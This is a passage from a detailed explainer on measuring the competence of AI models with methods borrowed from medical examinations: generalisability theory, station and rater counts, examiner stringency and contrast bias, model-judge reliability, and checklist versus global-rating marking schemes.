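More raters shrink only the last term, while more stations shrink both. The researchers' decision study compared ways of using 18 ratings per applicant.

| Stations | Raters at each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.81 |

With only one station, the reliability could not exceed 0.2663 / (0.2663 + 0.2872) = 0.48, however many raters were used. Asking each rater for more marks did not help either. Eva and colleagues had raters score communication, argument, suitability and overall performance separately, but the four scores were so similar that the analysis used only one.

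The mini-interview was designed to measure personal qualities rather than understanding, but the same arithmetic applies to any examination in which candidates do better at some stations than at others. Having ten model judges mark the same conversation with an AI model is like the school putting 18 interviewers in one room. The money would usually be better spent on more conversations about different cases.

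### One model and a pass mark

A regulator or hospital may want to know whether a particular model is good enough, regardless of how other models perform. The difficulty of the stations then matters, because a competent model can fall below a fixed pass mark if the stations are hard.

Generalisability theory handles this by adding the station component to the error. In the invented table the station component was 1, so the coefficient for 16 stations falls from 0.8 to 1 / (1 + 4/16 + 1/16) = 0.76. The school needs 20 stations to get back to 0.8. *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations* (Espada-Salgado, Ramirez-Mora and colleagues, 2026) describes a dental examination that needed about 12 stations to rank students and 17 to pass or fail them. In the Korean OSCE, the coefficient for pass-or-fail decisions was only 0.56 to 0.59.

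All these coefficients require a group of candidates who differ. With a single model, there is no candidate component and no ranking to preserve, so the examiner has to estimate the model's true pass rate instead. This is the share of stations it would pass if it sat every station the blueprint allows.

Suppose the model passes 18 of 20 independent stations. Its observed pass rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. A model with a true rate of 68 per cent would have about one chance in 40 of passing at least 18, so the examiner cannot quite exclude that rate. If the hospital requires a true rate of at least 80 per cent, 18 out of 20 is not enough. Passing 90 of 100 stations would be enough, because the interval would then run from about 82 to 95 per cent.

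A perfect score also leaves a lot of doubt about the failure rate. A model that fails 14 per cent of all stations has a chance of 0.86²⁰, or about 5 per cent, of passing 20 in a row. After 20 straight passes, the examiner can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. As a rough rule, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of stations, so it takes about 300 stations without a failure to show that a model fails fewer than one in a hundred. Showing that a model meets Leyton-Brown and Shoham's limit of one ridiculous answer in a thousand would take about 3,000 questions with no ridiculous answers.

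Examiners of doctors accept a good deal of this uncertainty. Marwaha describes the clinical examination for British psychiatrists in 2011, when candidates had to pass 12 of 16 stations. If the stations were independent, a candidate with a 65 per cent chance of passing each one would have had a 29 per cent chance of passing the examination, and a candidate with an 85 per cent chance at each would have had an 8 per cent chance of failing it. But a psychiatrist also has years of supervised work and other examinations on record. A model may have no comparable record, which is a reason to examine it on more stations.

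### Repeated runs and near-copies

Running one station a hundred times shows how reliably an AI model passes that station, but not how it would do on others. Suppose a model always passes 80 per cent of possible stations and always fails the rest. If the examiner picks one station at random and runs it 20 times, the model has an 80 per cent chance of scoring 20 out of 20. An examiner who counted those runs as 20 different stations would conclude that the model's failure rate was below 14 per cent, when it is 20 per cent.

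Most models are less rigid, but the same problem remains. Suppose a model passes half the stations 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, so its true pass rate is 70 per cent. The variance of its pass rate between stations is 0.04, and the average variance of its results between runs of the same station is 0.17. With s stations and k runs of each, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is √((0.04 + 0.17/k) / s). The table shows three ways of using 100 runs.

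| Stations | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 percentage points |
| 20 | 5 | 6 percentage points |
| 100 | 1 | 5 percentage points |

Repeated runs act like extra raters at one station, since they reduce only part of the error. They still help distinguish a model that answers erratically from one that reliably fails certain cases. An examiner with only 20 good stations should run each of them several times, but the repeats do not count as additional stations.

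Lee and Harris point out that a repeated measurement has no single correct definition. The investigator has to decide what may vary based on the conclusion they want to draw. Someone who wants to know how a model will handle the next patient has to vary the patients. Running the same cases again answers a narrower question, and using that result to answer the broader one makes the examination look more precise than it is.

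Near-copies cause a similar error that is harder to notice. An examiner might ask a language model to turn five cases into 20 by changing each patient's name, job and home town. A candidate that passes one version of a case will probably pass the others. If results on versions of the same case correlate at 0.8, the 20 stations carry about as much information as roughly six independent ones (20 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 5.9). Passing all 20 would rule out only failure rates above about 39 per cent.

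Near-copies help detect a model that responds to irrelevant details, as Model R did with the teacher and the bus driver. But the examiner should count all versions of a case as one station when calculating the pass rate. Real examinations can have a milder form of the problem. Eight of the psychiatrists' 16 stations came in linked pairs, so a candidate who misjudged the first may have started the second at a disadvantage.

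### What stations cost

Long examinations of human candidates are expensive. Al Ghaithi found a mean cost of $353 per candidate, though costs varied enormously between studies. The Mexican examination used 108 examiners and 124 simulated patients for 278 students. *Best practices for interviewing applicants for medical school admissions* reports that cutting a multiple mini-interview from twelve stations to nine reduced its cost from $915 to $495 per student, and that holding interviews online cut the total cost in one case from $61,887 to $10,145. Espada-Salgado and colleagues found few formal economic studies of dental OSCEs, so these figures are only a rough guide. Marwaha notes that long examinations also tire candidates, which eventually makes the results worse.

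*Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* illustrates the compromise between reliability and practicality. Its eight stations for senior trainee surgeons had a reliability of 0.7, and a decision study estimated that 14 would be needed to exceed 0.8. Both numbers are uncertain because there were only 13 candidates, but almost doubling the length of an examination of surgical operations would be difficult for any hospital.

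An AI model does not get tired, and it can take hundreds of stations at the same time. If another model plays the patient, an extra conversation needs no room, actor or timetable. Most of the work is then writing stations that are really different and checking that their medicine is correct. If a doctor needs four hours for each, 300 stations take 1,200 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. The examiner can use the same stations to test many models, but only while the stations stay secret.

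Marking costs more if doctors have to read every conversation. A model judge could mark them all cheaply, but if it has the same bias at every station, adding stations will not average it out.

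## Examiner bias in people and in model judges

In *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* (Faherty, Counihan and colleagues, 2020), twelve experienced examiners at an Irish medical school watched the same video of an actor playing an average student. Four passed the performance, six thought it borderline and two failed it, so the disagreement came entirely from the examiners. Adding stations and examiners removes some differences of this kind but not others.

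### Four kinds of bias

Examiner stringency is a consistent tendency to mark more strictly or more leniently than colleagues. Medical teachers call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves, though most examiners fall in between.

The halo effect occurs when an examiner's general impression of a candidate affects the marks for separate skills. Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, give the example of an examiner who lets a candidate's good communication influence all the other marks. The halo effect may explain why the raters in the mini-interview study gave such similar scores for communication, argument and suitability.

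The contrast effect makes a borderline candidate look worse after a good candidate and better after a poor one. Group bias means treating candidates differently because of their sex or ethnicity or, for AI models, the company that made them.

Differences in examiners' stringency largely average out if each candidate meets many examiners. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analysed 442 sittings of PLAB 2, the 18-station examination that includes James Horton's headache. Examiners' stringency had a standard deviation of about 0.98 marks on a 12-mark scale, more than the 0.83 for candidates' ability. Averaging over 18 examiners reduces the standard deviation of stringency to 0.98/√18, or about 0.23 marks. If all the candidates meet the same 18 examiners, stringency does not affect their ranking but still affects how many reach a fixed pass mark.

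Halo effects partly cancel out if each examiner forms a separate impression, but not if the same confident manner impresses all of them. This is a particular risk with language models because they write fluently. Contrast effects may not cancel out either, because each candidate in a circuit follows the same person from station to station. Someone who comes after the best student in the year is therefore at a disadvantage at every station. Group bias cancels out only if examiners are biased in different directions.

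### How much examiners differ

The best-known measurement of examiner bias comes from PACES, the practical part of the membership examination of the Royal Colleges of Physicians in the UK. Two examiners watch each encounter and mark it independently, and each candidate meets ten examiners in all. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) analysed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates. Differences between candidates accounted for 87 per cent of the systematic variance in marks, differences between examiners for 12 per cent and differences between stations for 1 per cent.

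Harasym and colleagues got a very different result in 2008 from a six-station examination of communication skills. Faherty and colleagues report that differences in examiners' stringency accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in that study, and differences in student ability for only 10.3 per cent.

These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on which other sources of variance the researchers counted. The PACES total leaves out case specificity and chance, which in Homer's data made up most of the 67 per cent of variance that he could not attribute to candidates, stations, examiners or sittings. The ratio of examiner variance to candidate variance is a fairer comparison. It was one-seventh in PACES, 1.4 in PLAB 2 and more than four in Harasym's examination.

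The candidates probably explain part of the contrast. Fewer than half of those who sat PACES passed, and more than half had trained outside the UK, so they may have differed from one another much more than students on a single course. PACES examiners also see the patients beforehand and agree on what to expect. Good preparation may explain why *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success* found that examiners at a French medical school contributed little to the variance.

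Examiners can also differ in how far apart they score good and bad performances. Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, attributes 34 per cent of the variance in scores to differences in overall stringency and another 7 per cent to differences in this spread. Subtracting a fixed number of marks from every lenient examiner's scores would not correct the differences in spread.

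### Adjusting marks for stringency

An examiner with a low average mark may be a hawk, or may have met weak candidates at a difficult station. McManus and colleagues separated these explanations with a Rasch model, a statistical method named after the mathematician Georg Rasch that places candidates, stations and examiners on one scale. It works as follows:

1. **Compare examiners who watched the same performances.** If A usually gives lower marks than B, A is the stricter of the two.
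2. **Link the pairs.** If B later works with C, and C with D, all four can go on one scale. The chain has to reach every examiner. When the researchers tried two consecutive sittings, the examiners fell into 19 unconnected groups, and they concluded that the method probably needs three sittings.
3. **Write each mark as a contest between the candidate and the obstacles.** If P is the chance of getting a particular mark rather than the one below it, then log(P / (1 − P)) = C − T − M − E. Here C is the candidate's ability, T the difficulty of the station, M the difficulty of reaching that mark, and E the examiner's stringency.
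4. **Estimate the values.** A computer program finds the values of C, T, M and E that make the actual marks most probable.
5. **Calculate the adjusted mark.** This is the mark the candidate could expect from an average examiner at an average station.

In PACES, M was 0 for the step from Fail to Pass, so a candidate with an ability of 0.5 at an average station has a 62 per cent chance of getting a Pass rather than a Fail from an average examiner. The standard deviation of stringency was 0.33. If the examiner is one standard deviation stricter than average, log(P / (1 − P)) is 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17, and the chance falls to 54 per cent. If the examiner is one standard deviation more lenient than average, the value is 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and the chance rises to 70 per cent.

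The adjustment changed few results, because each candidate had met ten examiners. Of the 10,145 candidates, 263 who had failed would have passed and 156 who had passed would have failed. That is about 4 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in Harasym's six-station examination. Ordinary measurement error mattered more. A candidate who scored exactly 41, the PACES pass mark, could plausibly have had a true score from 35 to 47.

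An adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of the examiner's stringency. After 50 candidates, that estimate had a standard error of 0.19, more than half the standard deviation between examiners. Stringency also has to stay fairly constant. Among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, the estimates from earlier and later sittings correlated at 0.60. McManus and colleagues therefore advise against telling hawks to relax, since a changing bias is harder to correct than a stable one.

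The Rasch model also leaves out interactions, such as when an examiner is strict only about heart murmurs or only with certain candidates. It can correct for an examiner's general strictness, but not for halo, contrast or group bias.

### The previous candidate

In 2011 Yeates, Eva and colleagues tested for the contrast effect in physicians in England and Wales who regularly assessed junior doctors. One group marked videos of three good performances, and the other marked three poor ones. Both groups then marked the same three borderline performances. The University of British Columbia's *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012) explains that examiners rated doctors more highly when the doctors they had seen before had done worse.

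Chong and colleagues report that the same effect appears in clinical and non-clinical examinations, in different places, and with both checklists of behaviour and global ratings. Examiners are mostly unaware of it. The researchers think examiners blend the performances they have seen, especially early ones, into a standard for judging the next. If so, written standards can't fully prevent the effect, because examiners interpret them by comparison with recent candidates.

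The time of day can also affect scores. Chong and colleagues cite a study in which the first students at a station scored 3.27 per cent higher than the last. They also cite evidence that tired examiners miss mistakes and become more generous, so it isn't clear whether fatigue usually raises or lowers scores.

### Sex and ethnicity

Women and white candidates pass PACES more often than men and non-white candidates. This could reflect examiner bias, or differences in performance with other causes, such as where the candidates trained. McManus, Elder and Dacre (2013), in *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, compared the paired examiners' marks to separate these explanations. They subtracted each examiner's mark from the mark the other examiner gave the same performance. If an examiner favours men, this difference will be systematically smaller for men than for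 women.

They tested more than 2,000 examiners in this way. As a check, they also tested for bias between candidates with odd and even examination numbers, where nobody would expect any. After correcting for the large number of tests, they found no examiner with a sex bias. One non-white examiner had an apparent ethnic bias in both the old and new versions of the examination, giving relatively higher marks to non-white candidates.

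The researchers then repeated the ethnicity analysis as if each station had only one examiner. This time, a very large number of examiners appeared to favour white candidates. Most were false alarms, because the analysis counted average differences between the groups of candidates as examiner bias.

The paired method compares examiners with their colleagues, however, so it would miss a bias that they all shared equally. The study is good evidence that PACES had hardly any unusually prejudiced examiners, but much weaker evidence that the examiners as a group had no bias. Panels of model judges trained on similar text have the same problem.

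### Why one model judge is not enough

A model judge, a language model that marks answers, avoids some faults of human examiners. If it marks each transcript in a new session, it does not get tired or compare the candidate with the previous one. But different judges may rank the same candidates differently, and asking more questions will not remove those disagreements.

Suppose several AI models answer the same q questions, and the same j judges mark every answer once. The error in the ranking has three parts:

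error = V(candidate × question) / q + V(candidate × judge) / j + V(rest) / (q × j)

The first part comes from questions that suit some candidates better than others. The second comes from judges who mark particular candidates higher or lower than other judges do. The rest is a mix of chance and more complicated interactions. A judge's general strictness is not in the formula because it does not change the order of the candidates.

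With one judge, j is 1. As the number of questions grows, the first and third parts shrink towards zero, but V(candidate × judge) remains. The generalisability coefficient therefore cannot exceed:

V(candidate) / (V(candidate) + V(candidate × judge))

The mini-interview had the same limit with the roles reversed, when all the raters sat at a single station.

Anand (2026) measured this limit in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using about 350,000 judgements. The candidates were 14 models, each with three different sets of instructions, and the judges marked every answer from 0 to 5. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one judge reached through another provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the fairer test of what an examiner would use today. The last two columns of the table give the number of judges needed for a reliability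 of 0.8 with 30 questions, when each judge marks every answer three times.

| Question set | Limit for one judge, from panel of nine | Limit for one judge, from six current models | Judges needed, nine | Judges needed, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |

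With current judges, the limit is often high enough to be harmless, but that also depends on the candidates. The candidates tested ranged from 2024 models to the leading models of 2026. Among neighbouring models in the true top ten, Anand found that a single judge got the order wrong 45 to 49 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

One judge's marks can agree closely across repeated runs and still depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with invented data. Repeated marks from one judge agreed at about 0.93, but the reliability of a single mark was only 0.74 when other judges and other wordings of the instructions counted as equally acceptable. Five runs of the same judge raised it to 0.78, while four marks from two judges using two wordings each raised it to 0.88.

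### Better instructions and paired comparisons

Changing how a judge marks can help more than adding judges. For MT-Bench, Anand compared a general marking instruction with the benchmark's own, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and programming. Switching to the benchmark's instruction, with the same questions and candidates, raised the limit for one judge from 0.623 to 0.798 and reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. The instruction, scale and reference answers all changed together, so the experiment can't show which helped most.

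Asking judges which of two answers is better had a larger effect. Anand had four judges compare answers from 12 models with answers from GPT-4o mini. One judge's limit rose to 0.986, with an uncertainty range of 0.934 to 1.000. Even the lower end of that range is above every limit in the table, although only 11 models remained in the final calculation.

Paired comparison has its own bias toward whichever answer the judges see first. The same model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first than second, and for one model the gap was 25 points. The typical improvement in the published comparisons that Anand collected was 7 points, so answer order alone could create or hide an improvement of that size. A paired comparison also shows only which answer is better. One treatment plan can win even when both are dangerous, so an examiner with a pass mark needs to compare each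 candidate's answer with one of known standard.

### Judges from the same family

A model judge might favour answers from models made by the same company, perhaps because those answers resemble its own. Anand found such a preference in 2026, but it explained only 0.8 to 4.8 per cent of the variance between candidates and judges. The judges came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the result may not hold for judges from other companies.

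Judges from the same family also tend to agree more with each other. In a separate panel of five open-weight models, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after Anand corrected for how much of the marking scale each judge used. Two judges from the same family therefore provide less than two independent opinions, though this result does not show that they favour models from their own family.

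Answer length mattered more than model family, explaining 13 to 17 per cent of the variance between candidates on the public question sets. Some of this effect may be deserved, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. But if the judges also reward padding, they can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. None of the usual agreement checks detected a built-in preference for long answers in Kishore's synthetic data. It appeared only when he compared the difference between the judges' and humans' marks with answer length.

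Anand found a similar gap between reliability and accuracy in older data on news summaries. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with a ranking by three human experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Human raters have the same limit

The formula also applies to human judges. For the summaries, Anand also calculated the ratio of the variance between candidates and raters to the variance between candidates. It was 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. The limit for one rater is 1 / (1 + ratio), which gives at least 0.88 for a model judge, 0.75 for an expert and 0.60 for a crowd worker. Anand admits that the task is dated and may make the models look better than they are, but replacing a model judge with one doctor will not necessarily make a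 ranking more reliable.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports an extreme example of examiner bias in people. Eight language models summarised the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated the summaries of 290 sentences from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings in total. One rater's scores averaged 2.86 and another's 4.35.

The usual analysis, which treats these three raters as the only people whose opinions matter, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample of possible raters, no difference was significant. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku could come first or last depending on which rater was removed.

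They calculated a reliability of 0.336 and estimated that reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters. That estimate looks optimistic, because the models' averages differed by less than the raters' disagreements alone would be expected to produce. The standard estimate of the variance due to real differences between the models would therefore be zero, and the data provide no evidence that any number of raters could rank these models.

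The ratings did follow length. The average number of emojis explained 78.7 per cent of the variance between models, and the gap between the best and worst models equalled the effect of about two extra emojis. When the researchers compared only summaries with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first. One rater showed no preference for longer summaries, while another strongly preferred them. Marking a diagnosis should be easier, because examiners can at least agree on many of the correct answers.

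### An oral examination run by AI

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes an oral final examination at New York University that AI models both conducted and marked. The examination was for a course on managing AI products, and 36 students took it in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. A voice system questioned each student about their own project and then about a business case from the course. The examinations lasted 22 minutes on average in autumn and 30 in spring. Because the candidates were students, the results show how model judges behave but not whether they would mark other AI models fairly.

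Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each marked the transcript from 0 to 4 on five skills. Each then read the other two judges' marks and reasons, without knowing which models had written them, and could change its own marks. Finally, Claude combined everything into one result.

| Agreement among the three judges | Autumn, before | Autumn, after | Spring, before | Spring, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical marks for a skill | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
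| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.80. The later figures reach that level, but they come from judges who had read each other's marks, so they do not measure independent agreement. The earlier figures better indicate how similarly the three models judge.

Most of the disagreement came from Gemini, which was a lenient examiner, or "dove". In autumn, its initial marks averaged 16.3 out of 20, compared with 13.7 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for Claude. After the exchange, its average was still 1.08 points higher than Claude's. Gemini changed its marks the most, which Ipeirotis and Rizakos take as a sign that it responded to evidence. But an outlier that simply moved towards the majority would also change its marks the most, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

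The instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 autumn examinations. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's, but he agreed with most of the stricter judges' deductions after reading the evidence they quoted. He may have been too generous to his own students, or the quotations may have led him to focus on faults over strengths. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call the comparison informal, and independent experts have not yet re-marked the transcripts without seeing the models' marks.

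The questioning had more obvious problems than the marking. In autumn, 31 per cent of the questioning turns contained two or more questions, which left students unsure what to answer. A program that detected such turns and asked for a single question reduced the figure to 11 per cent. When students asked the system to repeat a question, it often reworded it and changed its meaning. It also interrupted students who paused for five seconds to think, and it still interrupted their thinking after the researchers raised the limit to 15 seconds. Students found a voice cloned from a professor's aggressive, so the researchers replaced it with a calmer one.

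The system also failed to choose cases at random when told to. It picked the same one of eight cases in six of the first seven examinations. After the researchers removed that case, it picked one other case in 14 of the next 22. Students could have warned each other which case to expect. In spring an ordinary program drew the cases, and none came up in more than 22 per cent of examinations.

### Remedies and their cost

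The evidence that training examiners helps is poor. Faherty and colleagues cite one study that found no significant effect and another in which training made examiners stricter, though not consistently. The evidence for asking two examiners to agree on a mark is no better. When the twelve examiners in Faherty and colleagues' own study discussed the videos in pairs, reliability stayed about the same, and the average mark for the weak performance rose from 29 to 34 per cent. More extroverted examiners changed their marks less, which suggests that the more dominant person may sometimes win the argument.

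Having two examiners mark independently can reveal bias, but it requires twice as many examiners. Using the same people at separate stations would usually improve reliability more. McManus and colleagues reply that examiners may take more care when a colleague is marking beside them, which the usual calculations ignore. Pairing an examiner known to be strict with one known to be lenient would remove much of the need to adjust marks, but it requires years of data and makes scheduling harder.

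A school with one examiner per station can link its circuits by having all the examiners mark the same videos. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* describes an OSCE in which organisers filmed a few volunteers in the morning for this purpose. The school can also send in a candidate whose correct mark is already known. Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020), in *Standardized examinees*, trained twelve students to give fixed performances at surgical stations. Both methods take up examiners' time, and the second also uses places in the circuit.

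When the candidates are AI models, some remedies cost almost nothing. An examiner can start a new session for every transcript and divide the stations among several judges. If four judges each mark a quarter of the stations, the number of marks stays the same, but V(candidate × judge) is divided by four. Each station must have the same judge for every candidate, or differences in strictness between judges will affect the ranking. Reference answers add little to the cost of each mark, though somebody with medical knowledge has to write them. Showing each pair of answers in both orders doubles the cost of judging.

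Larger panels are also fairly cheap. Marking by three models cost New York University about $0.29 per examination in autumn and $0.96 in spring, compared with roughly $20 for two human graders. Anand found that, for a fixed total of 120 marks per candidate on MT-Bench, 30 questions, four judges and one run gave the smallest error.

Having people check the marks takes more time. Under New York University's rule, a person reviews an examination when Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point out of 20, or when Gemini is more than two points from their midpoint. In spring this applied to one student out of 37. But the rule applies only when judges disagree, so it can miss a bias they all share, such as rewarding long answers. Doctors should therefore also mark some randomly chosen transcripts without seeing the judges' marks. If each takes 15 minutes, one doctor can mark 30 transcripts out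 of 300 in about a day.

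## What checklists and overall judgements reward

Even fair examiners can credit only what the marking scheme includes. If each standard question earns a mark, a candidate who asks all of them will score well without needing to understand the answers. Whether an examination detects understanding can therefore depend on the marking scheme.

### Experienced doctors and the checklist

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors. Each interviewed two simulated patients with psychiatric problems for 15 minutes, and an examiner completed a checklist and a global rating. The practising doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

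The usual explanation is that an experienced doctor asks only the questions that will separate the most likely diagnoses, and loses checklist marks for each question skipped. This fits what Elstein found about early ideas. But the global ratings may also have been too high, since an experienced doctor's manner can impress an examiner.

Wood and Pugh objected in 2019 that medical teachers had based a doctrine on two psychiatry stations. They compared checklists with rating scales at 27 stations taken by hospital doctors in their first to fourth year of specialist training. At 13 stations, both kinds of score rose equally with training. Only one station matched the doctrine's prediction that more senior doctors would get higher ratings but not higher checklist scores.

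This evidence is much broader, but the two studies may not conflict. Doctors in their fourth year of training may still ask most of the standard questions, and the shortcuts that lowered the marks of Hodges's family doctors may develop only after years of practice.

### Which is more reliable?

Many medical teachers expected checklists to be more reliable than global ratings because they leave less to the examiner's opinion. In *The risks of thoroughness* (1996), Cunnington, Neville and Norman tested 96 students at the same eight stations. Examiners marked 39 students with detailed checklists and gave the other 57 a single global rating per station, without filling in a checklist first. The two methods were equally reliable, and their scores correlated about equally well with scores on a multiple-choice test.

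A 2015 review of 45 studies of simulated procedures and emergencies found that examiners agreed with one another about equally well when using checklists (0.81) and global ratings (0.78). Reliability across stations was higher for global ratings (0.80) than for checklists (0.69). By the Spearman-Brown formula, a checklist examination would need about 80 per cent more stations to match the reliability of global ratings. Some of the advantage of global ratings could be a halo effect that carries over with the candidate from station to station.

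Checklist scores and global ratings are both weak indicators of what a candidate knows. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that, among 142 trainee doctors, scores on a knowledge test correlated at 0.27 with global ratings and at 0.14 with checklist scores. The difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

### Thoroughness without selection

These studies all examined people, so applying them to AI models takes a further argument. A student with eight minutes cannot ask everything and has to select questions even when the checklist is long. A typed conversation with a model usually has no time limit. The model can ask every standard question about chest pain, which it has learned from many textbooks, and earn the marks without deciding which questions matter for this patient. Models do not always do this, and most of those that Mohamed and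 colleagues tested stopped before using all their turns. But training a model on checklist scores would teach it to keep asking questions.

Defenders of checklists reply that the problem is badly chosen items. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, tested this with 155 final-year students and six simulated patients. Each case had a checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians picked the items that would help a doctor choose between the competing diagnoses, and the researchers rescored the students on only those items.

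The shorter lists separated strong students from weak ones better, with an average item discrimination of 0.42 instead of 0.28. The simulated patients also filled in the shorter lists more accurately. Generalisability rose only slightly, from 0.504 to 0.533. To reach 0.8, a school would need about 21 cases with the short lists and 24 with the long ones.

Checklists can also give more marks for the most important actions. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe final examinations at Leeds that do this and in which examiners score related actions as a group. A student who measures blood pressure to within 5 per cent gets full credit, and one who is within 10 per cent gets partial credit. When the researchers replaced these marks with a simpler scheme, the result changed for eight students, or 3 per cent of the class. They describe this as about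 30 per cent of borderline students, but that figure assumes that the borderline group is a tenth of the class and includes all eight.

When checklist items are weighted, a candidate can lose more marks for leaving out one essential step than for leaving out five trivial ones. A scheme can also deduct marks for harmful actions, such as prescribing penicillin to a patient who has just said she is allergic to it, whereas a checklist that only adds marks cannot record them.

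### Two interviews, marked five ways

Examiners could also mark how each question follows from the patient's last answer. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating a Coding Scheme for Clinical Reasoning in History Taking*, sorted 80,558 exchanges between 210 second-year students and an AI patient into 12 types of behaviour. One type, the "relevant response", follows up something important that the patient has just mentioned. If a woman with a blood clot in her lung says she takes the contraceptive pill, asking how long she has taken it is a relevant response, whereas asking how old her father is would be a "routine question".

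Suppose a 34-year-old woman, Maria, has had chest pain since yesterday. In her script, the pain began suddenly and gets worse when she breathes in, and she gets breathless on the stairs. Her left calf has been sore since a 13-hour flight last week. She takes the contraceptive pill, and her mother once had a clot in the lung. Maria probably has one too and should go to hospital today.

Candidate A asks thirty routine questions in the usual order. A asks about allergies when Maria mentions the pill, and about smoking when she mentions her calf. A then lists six possible causes and recommends rest and painkillers. Candidate B asks six questions, starting with how the pain began, and Maria says that it started suddenly and hurts when she breathes in. B sends her to hospital.

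Each question after the first gets 2 marks if it follows up on something important in the previous answer, 1 if it is useful but does not do this, and 0 otherwise.

| B's next questions | Connection with Maria's last answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Is she short of breath? | Pain on breathing in may come from the lungs | 2 |
| Do her legs hurt? | Sudden pain with breathlessness suggests a clot, and clots often start in the legs | 2 |
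| How long did she sit still on the flight? | Her calf has hurt since she flew | 2 |
| Does she take the pill? | None, but the pill makes clots more likely | 1 |
| Has anyone in her family had a clot? | The pill is riskier for women with such a history | 2 |

B gets 9 marks out of 10. Suppose 2 of A's 29 later questions earn two marks, 9 earn one and 18 earn none. A then gets 13 marks out of 58. The score is a percentage of the marks available for the questions asked, so asking more questions doesn't raise it.

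| Marking scheme | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of 20 standard items | 18/20 | 6/20 |
| Six key items only | 6/6 | 5/6 |
| Key items, plus 4 marks for sending her to hospital or minus 4 for sending her home | 2/10 | 9/10 |
| Global rating from 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Relevance to the last answer | 22% | 90% |

A passes on the checklist despite sending Maria home, while B, who may save her life, fails. If the checklist is cut to the six key items, B also passes, having missed only the question about coughing up blood, but A still scores higher because thirty questions cover almost anything a checklist might include. B ranks above A only when the scheme also marks what the candidates do with the answers. The global ratings are what a careful examiner might give, but one who liked A's thoroughness, or worried about what B had skipped, could easily reverse them.

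Marking for relevance can reward a model for picking up the last thing somebody said, which language models are good at. A model that asked Maria whether she had enjoyed her trip would sound attentive. The examiner therefore has to list in advance which details in the script matter and which questions would follow them up. Marking for relevance can also penalise a sensible change of subject, as it did when B asked about the pill.

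The evidence that such marks track good reasoning is also limited. Chen and colleagues found that routine questions were associated with more thorough histories but were less predictive of a correct diagnosis. They linked better performance to organising the patient's story into a summary and asking about symptoms that would support or exclude a diagnosis. They checked these links on only one case, which is a narrow basis given case specificity.

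In *Assessing clinical reasoning in undergraduate medical students during history taking* (2020), Fürstenberg, Helm and colleagues rated 65 German students on eight behaviours in 325 filmed consultations. For recognising and responding to relevant information, one of the eight, final-year students averaged 3.64 out of 5 and less advanced students 3.74. Either this ability does not improve in the last year of medical school, or a single overall rating of it is too crude to show the improvement.

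### How accurately models apply these schemes

Marking every question in hundreds of conversations would take doctors a very long time, so a model judge would probably have to do it. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 mark the transcripts of ten filmed interviews on the Master Interview Rating Scale, which has 28 items scored from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the models' scores with 174 scores that experts had agreed on.

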